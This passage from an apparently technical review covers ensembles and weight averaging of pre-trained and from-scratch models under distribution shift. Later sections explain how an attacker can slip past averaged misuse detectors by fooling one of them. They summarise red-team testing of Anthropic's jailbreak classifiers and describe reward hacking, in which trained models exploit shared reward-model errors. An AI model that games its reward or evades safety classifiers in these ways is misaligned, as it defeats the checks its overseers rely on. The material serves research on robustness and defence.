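| Best single version on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best version | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Greedy output average | 81.9% | 49.4% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Output average of all versions | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The greedy soup was as accurate on new data as the average of all 72 models' outputs, but took only as much compute to run as one model. The gain was much smaller with a stronger model, ViT-G, which Google had pre-trained on about three billion images. A greedy soup raised its OOD accuracy to 85.02%, from 84.68% for the best single version.

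*Diverse weight averaging* (DiWA), which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2022, averages models from separate fine-tuning runs with varied settings. Its theory helps to explain what limits a soup. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, give the expected OOD error of an average of M models as

bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M + a locality term.

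The bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of infinitely many training runs. The variance is how much one run's predictions differ from that average, and the covariance is how much two runs' predictions differ from it in the same direction. The locality term grows with the squared distance between the models' weights. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6, averaging two models reduces the combined contribution of variance and covariance from 1 to 0.8, and averaging twenty reduces it to 0.62, but adding more models never brings it below 0.6.

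Averaging more models doesn't reduce the bias, which includes any fault that every run inherits from the shared pre-trained model. A network trained from scratch would have different faults, but its weights are so far from the other models' weights that the locality term could outweigh any benefit.

*Model Stock*, a 2024 method from Jang, Yun and Han, needs only two fine-tuned models plus the pre-trained one. It averages the two fine-tuned models and then pulls each layer back towards its pre-trained weights. If the two runs' changes to a layer form an angle φ, the fine-tuned average gets a share of

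2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ),

and the pre-trained weights get the rest. When both runs made the same change, the share is 1. At 60° it is two-thirds, and at a right angle it is 0. The reasoning is that a change both runs made probably reflects the task, while a change only one made is more likely to be chance.

*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same pair of fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 models. The OOD column averages ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

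| Model | ImageNet (ID) | Three OOD collections |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained (zero-shot) | 0.633 | 0.472 |
| First fine-tuned model | 0.782 | 0.413 |
| Second fine-tuned model | 0.784 | 0.419 |
| Soup of the two fine-tuned models | 0.790 | 0.436 |
| Model Stock | 0.797 | 0.489 |

The soup was better than either of the models it averaged, but still less accurate on new data than CLIP without fine-tuning. Model Stock was better than untouched CLIP on both kinds of data. The obvious difference is that Model Stock includes the pre-trained weights. Buades and Lisani did not include WiSE-FT among their baselines, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the angle rule improves on a fixed α of 0.5. Their own method searches for good mixtures of the same three models. When the search used only ImageNet images, the method scored 0.475 on new data, below Model Stock. Its larger gains relied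 on labelled images from the shifted collections.

The pull towards the pre-trained weights can also vary by layer. *LiNeS* (Wang, Favero and colleagues, 2024) keeps less of the fine-tuning in early layers than in late ones, on the view that early layers hold general features. Roh and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested T5x one layer at a time. In one setting, LiNeS keeps half of the change in the first layer and all of it in the last, with the share rising steadily in between. Across 70 fine-tuned CLIP models, this improved average accuracy on both ImageNet and the five OOD collections. Combining it with WiSE-FT gave a better trade-off between the two than WiSE-FT alone.

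The changes that fine-tuning makes to the early layers can matter little to the task itself. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each of eight image tasks in turn and tested it on the other seven. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other tasks from 48.3% to 38.0%. Scaling back the changes to the early layers raised it to 48.0% and lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned task only from 90.5% to 90.3%.

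### Why can weight averaging beat output averaging?

Averaging two models' weights takes less compute than averaging their outputs. In the soup experiments, it also tended to do slightly better on shifted images, though slightly worse on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues explain the advantage on shifted images by extending their theory of pooled spurious features.

In their simplified model, the first stage of prediction selects features and the second turns them into class scores. A feature that only one of the two models uses counts once under either kind of averaging. A feature that both use counts twice with output averaging, once for each model. With weight averaging, it counts four times, because it is doubled in each stage.

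Whether this helps depends on which features the models share. Suppose that the two models use V transferable and S spurious features in total, counting shared ones twice, and that they share v of the transferable and s of the spurious ones. As before, p is the probability that the new data reassign a spurious feature at random, and a higher score means higher accuracy on new data. The scores are

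- output averaging: ((1 − p)S + V) / √(S + 2s)
- weight averaging: ((1 − p)(S + 2s) + V + 2v) / √(S + 14s)

Take two models that each use five transferable and 20 spurious features, with p = 0.9. Either alone scores 1.57.

| Features the models share | Output averaging | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 3 transferable | 2.21 | 3.16 |
| 3 transferable and 2 spurious | 2.11 | 2.47 |
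| 10 spurious | 1.81 | 1.19 |

Weight averaging is better when the shared features are mostly transferable, but it can be worse than using one model when they are mostly spurious. The theory therefore explains the observed advantage only if fine-tuned models tend to share transferable features and differ in their spurious ones. That is plausible but need not hold for models fine-tuned on the same biased data. The advantage is also small in practice. Among the 72 CLIP models, the uniform soup was 0.7 points more accurate on new data than the average of all the outputs, and the greedy soup was about as accurate as that average.

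Lin and colleagues also tried to correct the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, which gives it too much influence on a WiSE-FT average. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time, but its confidence averaged above 70%. They repeated the fine-tuning with two standard techniques that discourage overconfidence, label smoothing (training on softened labels) and Mixup (training on blends of two images). WiSE-FT's average accuracy on the five OOD collections then rose from 63.0% to 64.9%. The fine-tuned model had also improved by 2.8 points, which could account for some of the gain. But dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging did nearly as well, so the reduced confidence was probably the main cause.

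### Where weight averaging fails

The results so far come from tasks on which CLIP does fairly well without fine-tuning. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tested WiSE-FT on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP does badly. The model has to name the species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the OOD images come from cameras in new places. WiSE-FT lowered the score on both old and new cameras, whereas it had raised both in the original WiSE-FT experiments. Scores are F1 out of 100, which combines the share of a species' photographs that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species.

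| Model | Original test: old cameras | Original test: new cameras | 2025 test: old cameras | 2025 test: new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 15.1 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 52.1 | 39.9 | 46.5 | 36.4 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 55.8 | 46.1 | 38.6 | 31.1 |

The 2025 figures come from two tables labelled with different types of F1 score. The tables probably use the same type, because their figures for zero-shot CLIP are identical.

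CLIP starts from a low score in both tests, so a weak zero-shot model can't be the whole explanation. The original experiments used a larger CLIP, and the two teams fine-tuned differently. Perhaps fine-tuning changed the smaller model's weights so much that averaging them with the zero-shot weights no longer worked well. A soup of five fine-tuned models, without the zero-shot weights, scored 37.6 on new cameras in the 2025 test, slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

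In the same paper, WiSE-FT worked well on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. CLIP fine-tuned on the sketches scored 62.4% on the other three styles, compared with 72.8% for zero-shot CLIP. Averaging the two models' weights gave 75.2%.

Weight averaging did worst in the LEVI experiments. On Amazon products other than books, averaging the weights of pre-trained and fine-tuned T5x gave an RMSE of 2.515, compared with 2.029 for the fine-tuned model. Unlike CLIP on photographs, T5x has no zero-shot skill at this task to preserve, and Roh and colleagues suspect that its language features don't suit the task.

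Results on familiar data did not reveal that the weight average would fail on other products, the shift where training from scratch helped most. Roh and colleagues chose the mixing coefficient using familiar data, and the weight average did better than the fine-tuned model on familiar books.

Weight averaging also has a limitation that would remain even with a strong pre-trained model. In the five-feature linear example from earlier, averaging the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights gives (1, 1, 1, ½, ½). This halves the weight on x₅, the task's spurious feature, but leaves the weight on x₁, the inherited one, at 1 because fine-tuning never changed it. When the spurious features vary independently, the weight-averaged model has a mean squared error of 1.28, which is better than the fine-tuned model's 2.00 but worse than the pre-trained model's 1.11 and much worse than the 0.61 from averaging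 the pre-trained model with the from-scratch one.

So WiSE-FT can reduce biases introduced by fine-tuning, while a small model trained from scratch can offset biases introduced by pre-training. The two methods can be combined by first averaging the large model's weights and then averaging its outputs with the small model's. The main LEVI comparisons do not include this combination.

### Getting the benefit from one training run

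A rival line of research tries to make one fine-tuned model use more features, so that there is less to gain from combining several. In *Fine-tuning with very large dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) fine-tuned models with *dropout* rates of around 90%, far above the usual ones. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal features to zero at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Their models did better on OOD data than both ensembles and model soups. Training from scratch at such rates is practically impossible because the network still has to learn its features, whereas a pre-trained model already has plenty.

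If one model can use many features in this way, ensembles may get some of their benefit from using more of the available features rather than from having separate models. Adding a small model trained from scratch would then be worthwhile only for features that the pre-trained model lacks, such as a particular user's rating habits.

GMixout, the method that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues propose, also works in a single run. It trains a random tenth of the parameters at a time while the others stay at reference values, then updates the reference values and draws a new tenth. They compared it with soups of five fully fine-tuned models, using CLIP ViT-B/16:

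| Test on new data | Soup of five | GMixout |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average over four training styles | 65.0 | 72.6 |
| Four ImageNet OOD collections | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 37.6 | 38.4 |

The advantage was large only on DomainNet. An older method, Mixout, selects a new random set of parameters at every step and always resets the rest to their pre-trained values. It scored only 54.4 on the ImageNet collections, so the details of the procedure matter a lot.

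WiSE-FT is also harder to beat than a soup. With CLIP ViT-B/16 at α = 0.5, it averages 64.4% on the same four ImageNet collections and scores 81.7% on ImageNet itself, where GMixout scored 82.8%. At α = 0.65, WiSE-FT nearly matches GMixout on ImageNet, at 82.6%, and still averages 62.8% on the shifted images. This comparison is approximate because the two teams fine-tuned their models separately, but their zero-shot figures agree to within about 0.3 points. On iWildCam, GMixout did better, scoring 38.4 on new cameras against 31.1 for WiSE-FT in the same team's tests.

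## How should the two models be weighted when the new data are unknown?

Choosing the weights for averaging two models' outputs by what works best on held-out labelled data from the training source favours whichever model fits familiar data better. That model may be the less accurate one after the data shift.

In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) averaged the probabilities from zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 and from a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. They varied the fine-tuned model's share to see how this affected accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

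| Fine-tuned model's share | ImageNet (ID) | Five OOD collections | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 58.4 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 61.1 | 67.5 | 51.2 |
| 0.3 | 78.6 | 61.8 | 69.7 | 50.9 |
| 0.5 | 82.2 | 60.2 | 72.0 | 46.8 |
| 0.7 | 81.8 | 56.4 | 71.2 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 53.7 | 70.6 | 36.6 |

The best share is 0.5 for ImageNet but 0.3 for the new data on average. Across the OOD collections, it ranges from 0.5 on ImageNetV2 to 0.2 on ImageNet-A, so a share chosen using labels from one kind of new data could be a poor choice for another.

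The loss can be much larger than in this table. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) combined the same two kinds of model and chose the weights by ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-R, the combination scored 64.7%, while zero-shot CLIP alone scored 77.5%. Tuning the weights on familiar data is safe only when the same model is better on both familiar and new data. That happened on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Tuning there matched the more robust model's 88.1%, while an untuned average scored 66.9%.

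### How an overconfident model outvotes a correct one

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because a more confident model shifts the average more. Suppose a pre-trained model and a from-scratch model classify a photograph of a dog on grass. The pre-trained model's logits for dog, cow and camel are 2, 1 and 0. The grass misleads the from-scratch model, whose logits are 1, 1.6 and 0.

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
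|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| From-scratch model | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| Average | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| From-scratch model, logits multiplied by 4 | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| Average with the multiplied version | 37% | 58% | 5% |

Multiplying the from-scratch model's logits doesn't change its answer on any image, so its accuracy stays the same. But the average now gives the wrong answer, and the from-scratch model's share would have to be below about 34% to correct it. If one averages logits instead of probabilities, multiplying a model's logits by 4 has the same effect on the answer as giving that model four times the weight.

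Neural networks often become overconfident because, once they classify their training examples correctly, they can still reduce their training loss by making their logits larger. How much the logits grow depends on the training procedure, so two models trained differently may well differ in confidence for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

### Calibrating each model before averaging

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate each model on held-out ID data, then average the two with equal weights:

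1. Divide all of a model's logits by a number T, called the *temperature*. A T above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its answers.
2. Adjust T until the model's average confidence in its top class equals its accuracy on the held-out data. In the experiments, 500 labelled examples were enough.
3. Do the same for the other model, then average the two sets of probabilities.

A theorem supports equal weighting on familiar data. If both models are calibrated, the classes are equally common, and the models' outputs are independent once the correct class is known, then adding their logits gives the lowest error of any rule that uses only their outputs. For instance, if one model in a two-class task gives "dog" 80% and the other gives it 60%, the correct combined probability is 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 86%.

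For new data, Kumar and colleagues analyse three cases:

- **The spurious features disappear.** The model that relied on them has no preference between classes, so the other model decides.
- **All features become less informative.** Both models are now overconfident. If they are overconfident by the same factor, adding their logits is still the best rule, because multiplying every logit by one number doesn't change which class comes first.
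- **The spurious features point to the wrong class.** The pair's accuracy then falls between those of its members.

They tested the method on 14 shifts. Each pair had a "standard" model, usually better on ID data, and a "robust" model that was better on OOD data. In some pairs, the standard model was fine-tuned and the robust one was linear-probed or zero-shot. In others, the robust model had been specially trained to depend less on spurious features. Eleven of the shifts were natural, such as satellite data from a new continent. The other three reversed a correlation, and their figures show accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst. The last column, and the natural-shift figures for the plain and tuned averages, are calculated from the published results.

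| Method | 11 natural shifts | 3 reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 65.2% | 60.9% |
| Robust model | 72.3% | 83.2% |
| Equal weights, no calibration | 73.4% | 71.8% |
| Weights tuned on ID data | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Equal weights after calibration | 74.5% | about 75% |

On the natural shifts, calibrated averaging did best, while tuning the weights on in-distribution data did slightly worse than using the robust model alone. Calibration raised mean accuracy by only about one point over plain averaging. More than half of that gain came from one dataset, DomainNet, where accuracy rose from 78.7% to 86.1%. On the reversed correlations, the robust model alone was about 8 points better than the calibrated pair, as the analysis predicts.

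In a comparison on six of the natural shifts, pairing a robust model with another robust model worked almost as well on new data as pairing it with a standard one. The mixed pairs scored 76.5% on OOD data, the robust pairs 76.2%, and the standard pairs 68.8%. The mixed pairs had a clearer advantage on familiar data, where they scored 91.8% against 89.7% for the robust pairs.

None of these experiments pairs a large pre-trained model with a small one trained from scratch. In such a pair, calibration should reduce the weaker model's influence, because a calibrated model that is right 40% of the time has an average confidence of 40%. But this may not be enough. The pairs that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested were also calibrated, and adding a ResNet-50 still made the strongest models less accurate on familiar images. The theorem doesn't apply to those pairs because the models' errors were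 not independent.

### Does calibration last after a shift?

Temperatures set on familiar (ID) data don't keep models calibrated on new (OOD) data. Kumar and colleagues found that, after calibration, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 1.6 points on ID data to 11.3 on OOD data for the standard models, and from 2.3 to 6.8 for the robust ones.

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by different amounts in the two models, so the less accurate model can still end up more confident. This happened with the satellite data, where the models identified land cover in Africa after training on other continents. The standard model was 72% confident and 56% accurate, while the robust model was 66% confident and 60% accurate. Together they were still 60.8% accurate, about the same as the robust model alone. The pair's accuracy depends on which model is more confident on the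 images where they disagree, which can't be determined from their average confidence.

Lin and colleagues regard this as a reason to correct overconfidence during training instead. After they calibrated a fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, its confidence on ImageNet-A was still above 60%, though its accuracy was below 40%. In their theory of pooled spurious features, such an imbalance lowers the combined model's accuracy. In a small three-class example, accuracy falls from 97.3% to below 94% when one model's logits are more than five times too large.

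BANG is the version of WiSE-FT from the previous section that adds label smoothing and Mixup, and it raised average OOD accuracy from 63.0% to 64.9%. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to, say, 90%, so making the logits ever larger no longer reduces the loss.

Better calibration seems to explain at least some of this gain. With the mildest label smoothing, the fine-tuned model's own OOD accuracy fell from 53.8% to 53.6%, yet the weight average improved from 63.0% to 63.6%. Fine-tuning with flipped, rotated or recoloured images didn't reduce overconfidence, and it improved the weight average by at most 0.4 points.

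The experiment with rescaled weights, which reached 64.1%, is weaker evidence. Lin and colleagues say that rescaling the whole network amounts to changing the mixing coefficient α, and they chose the best value separately for each OOD collection. The improvement could therefore come from using OOD labels to choose α. Rescaling only the final layer brought no improvement.

A from-scratch network can't take part in BANG's weight averaging, but one could train it with label smoothing and Mixup, then average its outputs with the pre-trained model's. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) gives some support for this. Ensembles were much better calibrated on shifted data when their members' training included label smoothing and a penalty on overconfident predictions. Adjusting each member's temperature before averaging also worked well. For single models,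 the best adjustments used OOD images unrelated to the task, which are easier to obtain than labelled examples of the shift itself. These results concern calibration, though, and a better-calibrated ensemble isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Setting the weight for each input

A single weight can't suit every input if the fine-tuned model is better on some and the zero-shot model on others. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculate a separate weight for each image. Their method, *variance reduction fine-tuning*, has three steps:

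1. Run both models on the training images and collect those that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong. Store the fine-tuned model's internal features for each one.
2. For a new image, find the distance d between its features and those of the stored images. To limit the effect of mislabelled examples, use the k-th nearest stored image instead of the nearest, with k set to 0.1% of the collection.
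3. Give the fine-tuned model the share 1 / (1 + e^((d − a)/b)) and the zero-shot model the rest.

The settings a and b are chosen using accuracy on held-out ID data. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model's share of the weight is 84% for an image at a distance of 0.5 and 46% for one at 1.6. The images closest to the stored ones were mostly of narrowly defined species, such as particular newts and butterflies, which the model had learned to recognise during fine-tuning. The most distant were tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

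Like Bates and Granger, Zhu and colleagues give more weight to the more accurate model, but they set the weights separately for each image, using distance to judge which model is likely to be more accurate. They found that the fine-tuned model's advantage shrank steadily as distance grew. Distance to the whole training set was a poorer guide, because zero-shot CLIP already gets most training images right.

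The next table compares their method with several alternatives using CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | ImageNet (ID) | Five OOD collections |
|---|---|---|
| Output average, share chosen on ImageNet | 82.2% | 60.2% |
| Output average, best share for OOD data | 78.6% | 61.8% |
| Output average, separate share for each image | 82.3% | 61.8% |
| Weight average, α = 0.6 | 82.4% | 61.9% |
| Weight average, α = 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% |

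Per-image weighting matched the best fixed share on new data without losing accuracy on ImageNet, and it needed no OOD labels. But averaging the models' parameters with α = 0.6 did equally well, and α = 0.5 did better on new data. Per-image weighting is therefore more useful for models whose parameters can't be averaged, such as a vision transformer and a small convolutional network.

Applying it to such a pair would require some changes. A from-scratch network may get nearly all its training images right by memorising them, so the stored images should come from held-out data. The method also assumes that the pre-trained model has some skill at the task without fine-tuning, but a language model may have none at predicting star ratings.

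Distance can also mislead because the method measures it with the fine-tuned model's own features, which may be spurious. If that model relies on watery backgrounds, a tortoise in the sea could look close to the sea turtles it was trained on, and the method would give the model a large weight on an image it gets wrong.

### Choosing one model instead of averaging

A stricter approach is to use only one of the models for each input. Zhu and colleagues tested this with five standard detectors of unfamiliar images, using the fine-tuned model for images that the detector classed as ID and the zero-shot model for the rest. OOD accuracy was between 57.3% and 58.4%, no better than the zero-shot model alone and well below the 61.8% from per-image averaging. Switching discards the information from the other model, and it can't correctly classify an image that both models get wrong.

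In *Efficiently Robustify Pre-Trained Models*, Jain, Behl and colleagues (2023) switch between parts of a single large model. They freeze its early layers and attach three heads, which are small sets of final layers. The clean head learns from ordinary images, the robust head from deliberately distorted ones, and the combined head from both. A smaller model, already trained to withstand distortions, is the large model's teacher on distorted images, and a copy of the original large model is its teacher on ordinary ones.

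For a new image, one method runs the clean and robust heads several times, each time setting a random selection of internal features to zero. A head whose predictions vary a lot across these runs is uncertain. Since a head can make consistent but wrong predictions, the method scores each head by multiplying its uncertainty by the difference between its prediction and the combined head's prediction. It then uses the answer from the head with the lower score.

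With a large CLIP model, this method had an average accuracy of 75.6% over six shifts, compared with 75.0% for WiSE-FT and 71.7% for zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 86.9% for WiSE-FT. Its largest gain over WiSE-FT was 2 points on artificially damaged images, the shift most like the distorted training images. It did slightly worse than WiSE-FT on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R.

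Jain and colleagues also trained from the small teacher without the separate heads or the copy of the original model, and got 73.5%. Adding both gave the remaining 2.1 points, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing between heads. The small model is useful here because of its special training, and it takes no part in the final prediction. All three heads share the frozen early layers, so switching between them can't remove a fault in those layers.

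### What each method needs and how it can fail

| Method | Data needed | Main way it can fail on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | A weak or overconfident model has too much influence |
| Equal weights after calibration | Held-out ID labels | The two models' confidence drifts by different amounts |
| Weights learned on ID data (stacking) | Held-out ID labels | It favours the model that fits familiar data |
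| Share set by distance | ID labels and both models' predictions on them | Spurious features make an unfamiliar input look familiar |
| Choice by uncertainty | Training images with artificial distortions | The real shift differs from the distortions |

More flexible methods learn more from the ID data, so they have more ways to depend on patterns that won't hold in new data. LEVI's adapting layers, which train only on ID data, have the same risk.

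Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, look for weights that make the ensemble less fragile to changes in the data, instead of only minimising its error on the data at hand. Their procedure avoids the compute-heavy search for a worst case that such methods often require, so it can handle large datasets. They test it on text classification under changes in label frequency, the groups represented and the period the text comes from.

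If a spurious feature never fails in the ID data, no method can learn from those data alone that it will fail elsewhere. Suppose every duck in the training data is white and every other bird is brown. A model that uses colour and one that uses shape would both be right on every example, so there would be no evidence for preferring either.

Knowing what the from-scratch model has seen can sometimes replace such evidence. LEVI's small network, for example, has learned nothing about films missing from the training data, so one could give it less weight on those films and more on films that many users have rated, without needing any OOD labels. Roh and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

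## Does combining models help when someone searches for inputs that fool them?

The tests so far used new data that nobody had chosen to cause errors. Some systems face people who try many inputs and keep the ones that fool the model. For these systems, whether any input fools both models, and how hard it is to find, matters more than how often both fail on ordinary data.

Suppose two misuse detectors each miss 1% of harmful requests, and their errors are unrelated. Only one harmful request in 10,000 would get past both, which would be excellent for ordinary traffic. But someone who makes 100,000 varied attempts should expect about ten to succeed, and people who learn from each attempt may need far fewer attempts to get one through.

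Chen proves that with three or more models, the correlations between each pair's errors don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose inputs come in four equally common kinds, and each of three models is wrong on two of them. In one group of models, all three fail on the first kind, and each fails alone on one of the others. In another group, each pair of models fails together on a different kind, and no model fails on the fourth. In both groups, every model is wrong half the time and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0, but all three models fail together on a quarter of inputs in the first group and on none in the second.

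How the models are combined also matters, because an attacker can get past an average by fooling only one of them. Suppose a system blocks a request when the mean of two detectors' logits is above 0, and a harmful request scores 2 on each. An altered version that scores −3 on one detector and 2 on the other has a mean of −0.5 and gets through. Blocking whenever either logit is above 0 would catch it, but would also block more harmless requests.

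### Ensembles of image classifiers

Researchers have studied this problem longest with *adversarial examples*, which are images with small deliberate changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ensembles seemed promising because an image altered to fool one member might not fool the others. To make this more likely, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained the members to differ in the probabilities they gave to classes other than their first choice.

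Such defences have generally done worse against attacks designed to defeat them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences against an attacker who knew how they worked. All three failed, and combining defences gave little more protection than the individual parts. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about ensembles that classify several transformed versions of an image. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes how Pang and colleagues' method proved less robust than it had first seemed when later tests let the attacks search for longer.

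Some ensembles did better against attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) reports much higher accuracy under attack when the attacker couldn't inspect the models, with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary images. In *ATHENA* (2020), larger sets of weak defences tended to be more diverse, and the worst of the larger sets resisted attacks better than the worst of the smaller ones. But *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that researchers had tested several diverse ensembles, including Pang and colleagues', only against existing attacks. None of that work tried to prove that an ensemble would withstand every attack of a given strength.

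These studies don't test a large pre-trained model paired with a small one trained from scratch. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika's from-scratch network, described earlier, matched the pre-trained one on ordinary images but did much worse on deliberately altered ones, so the from-scratch model in such a pair could be easier to fool.

### A probe and a classifier for detecting misuse

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of detector separately and together. The first is a small language model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads the conversation. The second is a *probe*, a linear classifier that uses the numbers the protected model computes at every layer as it processes the conversation. Neither is a from-scratch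 model in the sense used here, because the first is fine-tuned from a pre-trained model and the second is a form of linear probing.

The researchers used about 7,000 past exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain harmful information. They set every detector and every pair to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats, so that no combination could look better by refusing more. Averaging the logits of the probe and the small classifier let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either detector alone. Pairing the small classifier with another separate classifier, about a third of its size, helped only modestly.

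The probe's scores were also less correlated with the small classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This fits the idea that combining different kinds of models helps more. However, the probe was also more accurate than the smaller of the two classifiers, which may explain part of its advantage.

Training data can't explain much of the difference, because the probe learned from about a quarter of the classifiers' training exchanges. The detectors differ mainly in the information they receive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* suggests that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The comparison with past exchanges doesn't test that explanation.

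Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights using the same exchanges they tested it on, which favours the pairs, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier. A more serious limitation is that the exchanges were fixed, so nobody was adapting their attacks to the new pair.

Anthropic later built a system that gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk failure, meaning a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An earlier system with two separate classifiers and no probe had five such failures in 569,000 attempts.

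The new system failed 0.005 times per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the old one. But at the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce only 1.7 failures on average, and one or none about half the time. The live test is therefore weak evidence that the new system is better than its predecessor, though it is good evidence that the whole system is hard to fool. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the system uses the probe as a first screen to save compute. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar screen that passes uncertain cases to a language model.

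### When training searches for the scorer's mistakes

A search for inputs that fool a model can happen without an attacker. Developers often train a *reward model* on human judgements of which of two responses is better, then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model can then produce responses that score well only because the reward model overrates them, which is called *reward hacking*. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It also tends to select overrated responses.

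In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent this. They pre-trained five copies of T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. But two reward models with different pre-training seeds disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

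In the best-of-n test on summaries, the researchers measured how often the selected summary beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model:

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pre-training, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pre-training seeds | 90% |

Varying the pre-training more than doubled the gain from ensembling. A separate language model, which had not been trained on the same human judgements, also preferred the summaries chosen by the ensemble with varied pre-training. For a chat assistant, though, it had no significant preference between the two kinds of ensemble.

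Even ensembles whose members had different pre-training shared errors that training could exploit. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant's responses in the human preference data, but roughly 50% of responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, the members of the ensemble all rewarded the change.

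A reward model trained from scratch might not remove these errors, because it would learn from the same human judgements. For instance, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. This explains the lists less well, since they were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that different reward models can make the same mistakes on responses far from their training data.

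Later theory shows why shared errors matter so much. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the best possible result of training against a reward r. The trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to

original probability × e^(r/λ),

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose λ is 0.5 and one reward model in an ensemble of five overrates a response by 1 point. The average score is too high by 0.2, so the response becomes e^0.4, or 1.5, times as likely relative to correctly scored ones. If all five overrate it by 1 point, it becomes 7.4 times as likely, exactly as with a single reward model. Reducing λ to 0.25 raises these figures to 2.2 and 55.

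Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that adding reward models of the same kind shrinks the effect of their independent errors in proportion to 1/√n for n models, but does not remove any bias the models share on average.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study how the number of candidate responses affects the problem. Suppose J scorers' errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. If large errors are suitably rare, the expected overrating of the best-scoring of K responses, apart from any error common to all K, is at most

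√(2v ln K), where v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

In one of their tests, four scorers were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that lowers the limit by 18%, whereas four independent scorers would halve it. Increasing the search from 32 responses to 1,024 raises the limit by 41%, which more than cancels the 18% reduction. The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because the test used another model's scores as the standard of quality, and errors in that standard make the scorers' errors look more alike.

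Disagreement between the scorers can't reveal a shared error. If every scorer overrates a response by 1 point, their scores look the same as they would for a response that was 1 point better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a human rating or a checkable mathematical answer.

In Afrin and Shihab's experiment on mathematics problems with checkable answers, selecting answers by the average score from five scorers gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a typical single scorer. The gain could plausibly be from 0.3 to 5.8 points, and the model generating the answers was very weak. Averaging more clearly reduced how much the scores overrated the selected answers.

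### Using a small model to suppress memorised text

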